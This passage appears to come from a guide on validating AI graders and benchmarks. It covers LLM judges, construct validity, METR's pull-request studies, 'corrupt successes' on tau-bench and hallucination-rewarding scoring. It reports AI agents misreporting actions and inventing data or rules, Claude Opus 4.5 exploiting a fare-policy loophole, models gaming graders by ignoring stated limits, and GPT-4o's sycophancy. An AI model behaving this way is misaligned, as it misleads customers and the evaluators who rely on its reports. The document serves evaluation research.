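With two labels, these figures imply that the judge was right on only about 52% of the extra answers that the strictest rule passed to people, so disagreement between runs was a useful warning. But the strictest rule kept only answers on which all ten runs agreed, and the judge was still wrong on 19% of them. More runs would not correct those errors, because the judge makes them consistently.

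In the robustness tests, paraphrasing the students' answers made little difference, but replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy more than any other change the researchers tried. Some of the synonyms altered the meaning or broke the grammar, so some of the changed verdicts may have been correct. The researchers also replaced real answers with fixed text that contained no science, including empty phrases and attempts to influence the grade. The judge rejected more than 90% of these. In some of the remaining cases, it had filled in the missing justification from the reference answer. That rejection rate may be adequate for a classroom where few students try this, but it is less reassuring if a system can make many attempts and keep the one that scores highest.

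### When experts disagree too

Yagubyan cites a survey of earlier research in which human graders of generated text had kappas of 0.3 to 0.6 on subjective tasks. The judge in the table above, with a kappa of 0.375, falls within that range, so it may seem unfair to hold it to a standard that people don't meet.

A fair comparison requires two experts to grade the same sample separately. If their kappa with each other is 0.4, a judge with a kappa of 0.375 against each of them is doing about as well as the rubric allows, and the evaluator should work on the rubric first. If the experts' kappa is 0.8, the problem is the same judge's grading, and the evaluator should work on the judge instead.

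A language-model judge may do more harm than a human expert who makes equally many errors. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of answers, but experts err independently of one another, while the judge always errs by passing long, bad answers. A majority vote of three experts would be wrong on only 2.8% of answers, but running the judge three times would leave its error rate at 10%. A developer who uses the judge's score to choose between versions of an agent will tend to choose versions that write longer answers, which will push the error rate above 10%. Selecting by score makes systematic errors more frequent because the same behaviour is rewarded every time.

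People have systematic biases too, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* notes that human judges often favour assertive answers. An evaluator should therefore sort the disagreements by features such as length, tone, topic and the model that wrote the answer. If the judge mostly errs by passing long answers and failing short ones, it has a length bias that the overall rate does not show.

### When to validate the judge again

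A measurement of s and f applies to one judge, one rubric and one kind of work. A new judge model needs a new measurement, even if it comes from the same company. On MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first answer almost exactly half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was 12.5 percentage points away from half. A good result on one kind of work is also weak evidence of a good result on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on objective correctness.

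Small changes to the rubric or prompt can also change the grader's verdict. When Yagubyan reworded the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested.

A change to a much stronger system under test is easier to overlook, because the judge and rubric stay the same. Pombal and colleagues found that better models' failures were concentrated in work that was harder to judge. A judge that caught most of the old system's obvious mistakes may therefore miss most of the new system's, which are subtler, and f may rise even though the grader hasn't changed. Jain and colleagues assumed that each judge's error rates stay the same across models when they estimated the quality of new models' feedback. This worked well on their data, but they call it a strong assumption.

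The work needed to revalidate a judge depends on what has changed. If the judge model is new or the prompt has been reworded, the evaluator can rerun the judge on the old hand-graded sample. If the criteria have changed, people have to grade that sample again. If the system being graded is replaced by a much stronger one, the evaluator needs a new hand-graded sample of its work, because the old sample does not contain the new system's mistakes.

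## Does a pass mean what users need it to mean?

Suppose the refund desk's database check makes no mistakes, passing every attempt that leaves the refund database in the expected state and failing every other. An agent can still pass while telling a customer that the money will arrive tomorrow, when the policy allows ten days, or while inventing a reason to refuse a refund. Lowering the grader's error rates wouldn't help these customers, because s is already 1 and f is already 0. The criterion leaves out what the agent tells customers, which they depend on.

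Psychologists call the missing property construct validity, the degree to which a score supports the claim people base on it. They developed the idea for tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. At the refund desk, the claim might be that the agent serves customers well, while the evidence is a count of correct database entries.

### What benchmark builders check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept those that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each remaining paper.

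Most of the papers (78%) defined what their benchmark measured, but nearly half of those definitions were of disputed concepts, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, 31% compared it with a more realistic setting, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

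These percentages are approximate, because the questions called for judgment. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including many that buyers see.

One of the review's examples shows how a sound test can support a false claim. Students take AIME, a mathematics exam, without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score may be accurate and still not predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

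### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Researchers can measure the gap directly in software, because maintainers of open-source projects decide whether to merge each proposed change into the main code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small comparison on 18 tasks from two large projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests written by the projects' own developers in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's proposed changes and judged that none was ready to merge.

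Four of those 15 pull requests had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and two had other faults such as code that was hard to maintain. In one, the main function was wrong and the tests had missed it. Apart from errors in the main function, these problems were about as common among the 11 pull requests that had failed. This suggests that passing the tests is a poor guide to whether the rest of the work is acceptable, though four passes are too few to establish this.

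In the larger study, by METR (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 issues. They also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had merged years before. METR didn't tell them which pull requests came from people and which from models. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, which shows how much such decisions vary.

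METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its work accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the automated tests, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would decline to merge roughly half of the pull requests that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise.

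The maintainers rejected pull requests mainly because they didn't fix the issue, broke other code, or fixed the issue with code that was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Better tests could catch the first two problems, which are false passes like those that Yu and colleagues found. A test that only runs the program can't detect poor style, however thorough it is. The faults also vary between models. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

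The study may overstate the gap because METR counted every pull request that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. OpenAI's audit showed that some SWE-bench tests reject good work, and METR's own check found this problem on one of 27 issues. If maintainers recognized some of the original human repairs, 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. The study may also understate the gap, because METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, the most common fault in the earlier comparison.

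The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a pull request after review. So METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, or that benchmarks are useless for comparing them. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better. The study does show that, for these models, a 60% score didn't mean that 60% of the repairs were ready to use.

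### Correct results and broken procedures

In customer service, the result can be right while the way the agent reached it is unacceptable. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this a corrupt success. The agent reaches the correct end state but breaks at least one of six requirements along the way:

| Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Comply with policy | The agent takes an action that the rules forbid |
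| Describe policy truthfully | The agent tells the customer about a rule that doesn't exist |
| Report actions truthfully | The agent claims to have done something it hasn't done |
| Report data truthfully | The agent makes up a price or confirmation number |
| Respect the customer's wishes | The agent ignores a stated preference |
| Answer questions | The agent leaves a direct question unanswered |

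They ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5, acting as a judge, read the transcripts along with the policy and the expected result. The last column below is the share of each model's reported successes that broke at least one requirement:

| Model and domain | Reported success | Success with all six met | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
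| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral's model beats Kimi at retail tasks on the benchmark's original score but falls behind when all six requirements count. It complied with policy in only 50% of its retail attempts and reported data truthfully in 59%, compared with 73% and 91% for Kimi. A shop that chose between them by the original score would get the model that misinforms customers more often.

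The researchers checked by hand all 131 corrupt successes that the judge reported in the airline domain, and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. Some of the false alarms came from differences in wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". Because the check covered only reported violations, it can't show how many the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own transcripts, and Pombal and colleagues found that it is lenient towards its own errors, so GPT-5's figure of 27% may be too low.

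We also can't tell from the range of 27% to 78% how many customers would have been harmed. The six requirements count equally, so an attempt fails for slightly misstating a rule just as it does for making a forbidden payment. A company that adopts this method should decide which violations it could tolerate.

### Grading the outcome or the process

These findings are mostly compatible with Anthropic's advice to grade what an agent produced and leave it free to choose its own path. That advice targets graders that require particular tool calls in a particular sequence, and Cao and colleagues mostly don't require a set path. They compare what the agent said with what it had seen and done, and compare its actions with the rules. An agent may look up the order before or after the policy, as long as it doesn't misreport either.

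A grader should check a step only if someone would object to its being skipped. For example, it should check that the customer's identity was verified before a refund was paid, because skipping that step exposes the shop to fraud even if this customer was honest. It should ignore a second reading of the policy unless the delay matters.

When grading by outcome, it can be hard to decide whose outcome counts. In one τ²-bench task, a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to change flights, but the airline's policy doesn't allow changes to that kind of ticket. The expected answer is to refuse, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed the task by using a loophole. According to The Decoder, the model noticed that the policy allowed cabin upgrades on every reservation, so it upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight under the rules for the higher cabin.

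Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents the case as a model outpacing its benchmark, and the customer would probably agree. The agent found a better solution than the test's designers had imagined, but they had stored only one acceptable result. Checking each step against the wording of the policy would have passed the solution.

The airline also has a reasonable complaint. It wrote the rule to stop people with its cheapest tickets from changing flights, and the agent arranged a change. The model's system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.5*, is more cautious than the announcement. It describes the solution as technically within the letter of the policy, and reports a second loophole in which the model treated cancelling and rebooking as something other than a change. Anthropic also found that the behaviour stopped when the policy stated that its purpose was to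 prevent changes by any route.

An evaluator can use the same remedy. If the airline wants to forbid the result, the agent's policy should state that, and the grader is then right to fail the upgrade. If the airline objects only to direct changes, the grader should accept either a refusal or a permitted upgrade. Cao and colleagues found similar cases in τ-bench, where one check accepted a legitimate alternative but the database check rejected it because the database had changed.

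### Partial or all-or-nothing credit

Evaluators have to decide how to score an agent that completes most of a task with dozens of steps. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma et al., 2026) criticizes the all-or-nothing grading in OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the desktop benchmark. In one task, the agent has to read emails, find the genuine approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist across ten files. The grader makes a single comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. On the public leaderboard, one of the best models scored 0 on this task, while two weaker models scored 1.

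Shi and colleagues work for Scale AI, which sells data for training and evaluating AI systems, so their employer gains if customers believe good graders are hard to build. Their first example also doesn't prove the grader was wrong, because the stronger model may have made a mistake that would have ruined the checklist. Their second example is more clearly a fault. In a scheduling task, an agent that arranges the meeting with a minor formatting difference gets a zero, the same score as an agent that never tried.

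All-or-nothing scores also change faster than the underlying skill. If a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it completes all 20 in about 36% of attempts. At 97% per step, it completes all 20 in about 54%. A grader that gave equal credit for each step would report 95% and 97%. Users can see from the all-or-nothing score how often the work is complete, while developers can use the partial score to see how much of it is right.

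Anthropic favours partial credit for tasks with several components. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately, and a developer needs to see the difference.

Partial credit can hide a fatal error. Shi and colleagues took 38 tasks from Scale's own training data, in fields such as finance and law, and changed the most important number in each reference solution. All 38 automated graders had given the original solutions full marks, and none failed the altered ones. Twenty-five still gave full marks. The other 13 detected the error, but it was one item in a weighted average, so the score fell by between 0.4% and 10.7%.

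They recommend both kinds of credit. A few essential facts serve as gates, so an error in any one fails the whole piece of work, while the remaining items earn partial credit. At the refund desk, a grader that gave equal weight to identity, policy, amount, tone and confirmation would award 80% to an agent that paid the wrong amount. If the amount and the identity check were gates, that agent would fail, but the developer could still see which parts it had done well.

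### One success or consistent success

Evaluators who repeat each task have two common ways to combine the results. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent's chance of success on a task is r, and attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

pass^k = rᵏ

With r = 0.75 and k = 3, pass^k is the 42% mentioned earlier and pass@k is about 98%. The same agent can look nearly perfect or rather unreliable, depending on which figure a company reports.

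Pass@k suits work where a user can easily recognize a good attempt. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can generate ten repairs and keep one that passes. A customer at the refund desk gets only one attempt, so pass@k overstates how well the agent will serve that customer. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect the same service every time.

Both formulas apply to a single task. An evaluator scoring a whole test has to calculate each task's value and then average them, because putting the overall pass rate into the formula gives a different answer. GPT-5 passed 79% of its attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all four of four attempts on about 39% of the tasks and at least one of four on nearly 100%. The measured figures were 58% and 92%, because GPT-5 nearly always passed some tasks and nearly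 always failed others.

This matters when a company decides how to use an agent. Suppose four kinds of request are equally common. An agent that always handles three of them correctly and always fails at the fourth has a pass rate and a pass^3 of 75%, and the company can send the fourth kind to a person. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every kind has the same pass rate but a pass^3 of 42%, and sending one kind to a person would still leave it failing a quarter of the other requests.

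Scores fall much further when a pass requires both consistency and proper procedure. GPT-5 succeeded and met all six of Cao and colleagues' requirements on all four attempts for only 24% of retail tasks, the highest figure for any of the three models in either domain.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, measured consistency on 108 professional tasks from Agents' Last Exam. They ran five agents five times on each task and sorted the scores into pass, partial and fail. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of tasks changed band between runs. They also cite an analysis of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, where the overall score varied by up to 6 points depending on the run chosen, more than enough to change the order of neighbours on the leaderboard.

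The same researchers checked 84 recorded passes to see whether the grader gave the same verdict when rerun, whether the answer came from work the agent had actually done, whether the agent's final report was true, and whether the result was stable. Only 19 passes (22.6%) met all four conditions. The other 65 are not necessarily false, because a pass was also counted as failing if its grader could not run again on the saved files. On Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes met the conditions, and instability was the most common reason for failing.

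### Comparing the score with complaints

An evaluator can look for a gap in the criterion without running the agent at all. The method is to imagine that a user has accepted the work, list everything the user might complain about later, and mark which complaints the grader would have detected. For the refund desk's database check, the list might begin like this:

| Complaint | Would the database check detect it? |
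|---|---|
| A customer did not get the refund due | Yes |
| The amount was wrong | Yes |
| The agent promised a refund that wasn't due, then didn't issue it | No |
| The agent gave a false reason for refusing | No |
| The agent issued a refund without verifying the customer's identity | No |
| The customer had to explain the problem three times | No |
| The agent handles the same request correctly one day and wrongly the next | Only if the evaluator repeats the task |

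The broken promise is easy to miss because no refund is due in that task. The database is in the expected state, so the agent passes, even though the customer is waiting for money that will never come.

Any list the evaluator imagines will be incomplete, so they should also read real complaints. Anthropic advises teams to turn failures from their bug tracker and support queue into tasks, and considers 20 to 50 tasks a good start. It describes how Descript tested its video-editing agent for three things users wanted: that it not break anything, that it do what they asked, and that it do it well. People other than the user may also have complaints, as the airline did.

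Counting past complaints shows which gaps matter most. If 30 of a shop's last 100 complaints concerned a missing or wrong refund, the database check covers 30% of the complaints. For each other kind of complaint, the evaluator can add a check or avoid claiming that a pass covers it. A compromise is to report a check without counting it in the final score, as the coding benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026) does for tasks in which agents write tests. It uses a language-model judge to assess whether the tests are in the right place and follow the project's conventions, and a buyer who cares about conventions can look at those verdicts.

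The last step is to compare scores with what happens when people use the work. The evaluator can give users or supervisors a mix of passing and failing work with the verdicts hidden, and record how much of each they accept. If they accept 80% of the passes and 75% of the failures, the grader's verdicts barely predict what they will accept. If several versions of an agent are in use, the evaluator can also check whether the higher-scoring ones cause fewer complaints.

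The time needed to fix an agent's work is often more informative than a yes-or-no verdict. In METR's 2025 comparison, none of the four pull requests that passed the tests was ready to merge. METR estimated that each would take about 26 minutes to fix, while the original human work took an average of 1.3 hours. An agent that leaves a third of the work could still be useful. METR calls these estimates rough, and the people who made them had not written the original code.

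Each of these measures has weaknesses. Anthropic notes that user feedback is sparse, leans towards severe problems and rarely explains what went wrong. A customer whom the agent wrongly refused may never write again, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that the customer accepted the refusal. Comparing two versions on real users can take weeks. User approval becomes even less reliable when a system is trained to earn it.

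Experts also accept work without checking the claim that matters. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined code changes that coding agents claimed would make software faster. In most of the merged changes that included tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that anything had improved. The study found no association between including a test and getting the change merged. A merge is therefore evidence that the code suited the maintainers, but someone still has to measure its speed to show that it runs faster.

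### When a narrow measure is enough

All this may be too much to expect of a test. A database check is useful because it is narrow. It takes few resources to run and gives the same result every time, and a developer knows exactly what a failure means. Broader graders lose some of these advantages. When Shi and colleagues gave Scale's language-model judge three identical copies of a piece of work, it returned scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a grader written in code scored all three alike. The database check is the better choice for a team that wants to know whether yesterday's change broke the refund system.

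A narrow measure can support a claim that is equally narrow. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but they find less clear support for treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning. A narrow measure can also lead people to underestimate a system. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because the company's tests used single-step coding problems, while the model's gains were on longer tasks.

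The shop's test results support the claim that its agent left the refund database in the expected state in 62 of 100 test cases. To claim that the agent resolves 62% of refund requests, the shop would also need evidence about the agent's explanations, its identity checks and the customers who came back.

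## What habit would maximizing the score teach?

The refund desk's database check ignores what the agent tells customers. This does limited harm while the shop uses the score only to see how the agent is doing. It does more harm once somebody uses the score to decide which changes to the agent to keep, because they will then keep any change that gains points by making the messages worse.

A score teaches habits most directly when it is used in training, which strengthens whatever behaviour the grader rewards. But a score can shape a system without being a training reward. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers in effect optimize scores throughout a model's development, including when they select its data and algorithms. Companies that build on finished models do the same when they choose a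 model or a prompt. Anthropic lists such uses among the benefits of good tests, which give researchers a metric to optimize and let a team adopt a new model in days instead of weeks.

Suppose the shop tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score. One prompt tells the agent to limit each message to a single line. Shorter conversations give the agent fewer chances to make a mistake, so its score rises from 62% to 65% and the shop keeps that prompt. The agent now refuses refunds without explaining why, although nobody decided that it should.

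### The laziest system with a top score

An evaluator can look for such habits before running any agent by describing the laziest system that would get the top score, then asking whether a user would want it. "Laziest" means that the system does only what the score requires. It may still take many steps, but it skips any judgment that earns no points.

For the refund desk, the evaluator starts with the refund database, which is what the grader checks. The least an agent can do to score 100% is look up each order, apply the policy and pay the right refunds, without sending any messages. Customers would not want an agent that never replies, but it could still get a perfect score. The exercise shows that the score requires an agent to understand the policy and find the right order, but not to communicate with customers.

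The database check doesn't score how clear an explanation is, so clear explanations may survive if they don't lower the score. A grader that gives more points for a bad habit than for a good one is worse, because better optimization then makes the system less useful. The scoring of factual questions is a well-studied example.

### When guessing pays

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state plausible falsehoods with confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this persists partly because most tests reward it. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability c of being right earns c points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever c is above zero.

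The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty L for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

c − (1 − c) × L

This is positive only when c is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the evaluator sets

L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75, and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 paper.) Giving t points for "I don't know" and zero for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

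Consider two invented models that both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others. One guesses and the other abstains:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that guesses (70 right, 30 wrong) | Model that abstains (60 right, 40 unanswered) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

The models have the same knowledge, so the choice of penalty alone determines which one a buyer would see at the top of a leaderboard.

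### How common the incentive is

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. SWE-bench, for example, gives the same zero to an agent that submits a wrong repair as to one that reports it couldn't find the fault, although the wrong repair takes up more of a programmer's time. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language-model judge with a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some factual errors earns 5 or 6.

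They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column below applies a penalty of 1 to the figures in the 2026 paper:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports another run in which GPT-5-mini abstained less often, on 52% of questions, and o4-mini's accuracy was still 2 points higher.

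When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and scored 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. So GPT-5-mini's abstentions, not a lack of knowledge, explain its lower accuracy in the first run.

A second experiment looked at the choice a developer would face. The researchers took four leading models and added a simple check against hallucination. Each model answered a question twice, then compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The check reduced wrong answers for every model, but it also removed some right ones:

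| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Penalized score without check | Penalized score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The penalized score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer. For all four models, a developer would reject the check if choosing by accuracy but adopt it if choosing by the penalized score. The experiment doesn't show how often developers have made this choice or how much hallucination results from it. The same researchers argue that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, produces falsehoods before any benchmark plays a part.

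### Telling the system how errors count

The models in the table above didn't know about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. When they told the models that guessing was worthwhile only above 50% confidence, the scores without the check rose by 3 to 20 points out of 100. The models could adjust to the penalty, as students do when they are told that an exam deducts marks for errors.

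Even a hidden penalty for wrong answers makes the check worth adopting, but the penalty should be stated, mainly for fairness. If it is secret, a model's score depends partly on whether its level of caution happens to match what the evaluator wants. If the test states it, one model can be best at every threshold by abstaining more as the penalty rises. An evaluator can test whether a model does this by running the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the shares of right, wrong and missing answers.

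A penalty can also teach an unwanted habit. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a system that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. The researchers reasonably interpret the negative scores as a sign of overconfidence, but no user would want a system that never answers. Reporting accuracy beside the penalized score makes such a system easy to spot.

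The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* doesn't treat the argument as new, and the researchers themselves cite work on penalties from 1970, as well as exams that have long deducted marks for wrong answers. They claim that stating the rule in the question and changing benchmarks already in use are new. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which score answers during training. If a reward model scores long, confident answers above accurate ones, training will make the system more likely to fabricate detailed answers.

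The researchers also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. Sorting answers into right, wrong and unanswered also leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912, but check". The appropriate penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator.

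A few evaluators now count errors separately, as SimpleQA has from the start. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that gives as many right answers and as few wrong ones as possible, though developers often quote only SimpleQA's accuracy figure. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, according to Kalai and colleagues. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, reports a hallucination rate as well as accuracy. In April 2026, Live in the Future noted that GPT-5.5 had the benchmark's highest accuracy to date, 57%, but also a very high hallucination rate, which the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed.

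### Testing only one side of a decision

Anthropic encountered a similar problem when it built tests for web search in Claude.ai. If every test question requires a search, a system can get a perfect score by always searching, without learning to decide when a search is needed. Users would then wait for a search even on questions the model could answer without one, such as who founded Apple.

Anthropic therefore tested the model both on questions that need a search, such as today's weather, and on questions it should answer from memory. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the test. Anthropic gives no figures for the improvement, but a system that always searches would now fail every question it should answer from memory.

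The proportions of the two kinds of case also matter, because an agent learns a default from them. At the refund desk, an agent that can't tell whether a refund is due will score better by paying, since paying is right in 60 of the 100 tasks. If only 20% of the shop's real customers qualify, the same default would be wrong in four out of five doubtful cases. Separate pass rates would reveal the habit, but a developer who chooses by total score still rewards it.

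### Penalizing obedience

The faulty METR tasks mentioned earlier show how a grader can reward ignoring instructions. The instructions allowed an agent to stop at a stated target, but the grader required more, so an agent that stopped there failed. According to Anthropic, models that ignored the target scored better.

An evaluator who looked only for false fails would fix the threshold but miss a second problem, which the laziest-system exercise reveals. The perfect system for these tasks treats a stated limit as optional. This might be harmless when the goal is a faster program, but it is a bad habit in an agent that a customer has told to stop after finding three hotels, or to spend no more than a fixed amount on computing.

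Anthropic says the fault penalized models like Claude, so it has a stake in the claim, and it doesn't say how many points any model lost. But the direction of the effect follows from the rule, because whenever the instructions and the grader disagree, systems score better by guessing what the grader checks than by doing what the user asked. The unstated function names in SWE-bench create the same incentive, and GPT-5.2 was reasoning about what hidden tests would check when it added `edit_only`.

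### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. This signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreement, so telling them they are right is an easy way to earn a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

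Several checks stood between this model and the public:

| Check before release | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | They concentrated on direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small group of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
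| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said the model felt slightly off |

Only the experts noticed anything, and OpenAI released the update because the numbers disagreed with them. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same kind of feedback that the update had trained on, so it was not a fully independent check. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a trial that counts approval, whether or not its advice is good. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A short trial can't record whether a user who likes an answer today will regret following it a month later.

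This case doesn't prove that the thumbs signal was the main cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and also found that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a launch over behavioural problems even when the user data looked good.

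### Tests to run

Test writers can fix one-sided tests by writing cases in pairs that differ only in the fact that should change the decision. At the refund desk, two customers send the same message about the same headphones, but one bought them 10 days ago and the other 90 days ago, after the refund period ended. The agent earns credit only if it gets both right. An agent that always grants the refund would get half of the individual cases right but pass none of the pairs, and one that decides by coin toss would pass a quarter of the pairs on average. A test for sycophancy can instead vary a fact that should not matter, such as whether the user presents a business plan as their own or as a rival's. If the model rates the plan higher when the user claims it, the model is responding to the user rather than to the plan.

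Evaluators also need a second measure that nobody optimizes. At the refund desk, someone who plays no part in choosing prompts could read and rate 50 conversations each month. If the database score rises while the reader's ratings fall, the shop has found a bad habit that the score rewards. If the shop starts using the reader's ratings to choose prompts, it will need another measure.

The second measure must also detect the habit in question. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain that this can't replace a hallucination rate, because a model that gave only wrong answers, each with a stated confidence of 0%, would have a calibration error of zero. For the GPT-4o update, a trial based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was too close to the training signal, and the automated tests covered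 too little behaviour.

A third test simulates optimization without training anything. The evaluator has the system answer each question n times, takes the answer the grader scores highest, and asks people to rate it without telling them n. Repeating this with larger n shows how people's ratings change as answers are selected more strongly for the grader's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed reward model in place of people and trained other models to imitate it. Optimizing harder against an imitation kept raising the imitation's score, but the fixed model's score rose at first and then fell.

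Simple arithmetic shows why ratings can rise before they fall. Suppose 70% of a system's answers are good, 25% are plainly bad, and 5% are bad in a way that the grader loves, such as a long answer full of invented detail. The grader ranks these flashy answers first, good ones second and plainly bad ones last:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Chosen answer is good | Chosen answer is flashy and bad |
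|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 5% |
| 2 | 84% | 10% |
| 4 | 81% | 19% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 50 | 8% | 92% |

When the grader chooses between two answers, it mostly helps by discarding plainly bad work, but when it chooses among 50, it almost always finds a flashy answer and picks it. A validation study that scored answers one at a time would have made this grader look respectable, because it goes wrong on only 5% of them. The evaluator should therefore test the grader on sets of answers at least as large as those it will choose from in practice.

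This probe can reveal only habits that the system already shows occasionally. If one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, choosing among ten will turn it up about 1% of the time, while training might make it common. The probe also requires a grader that gives a range of scores. If the grader only passes or fails work, all the passing answers tie, and the evaluator has to compare passing work from systems optimized to different degrees.

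### Would you publish the rubric?

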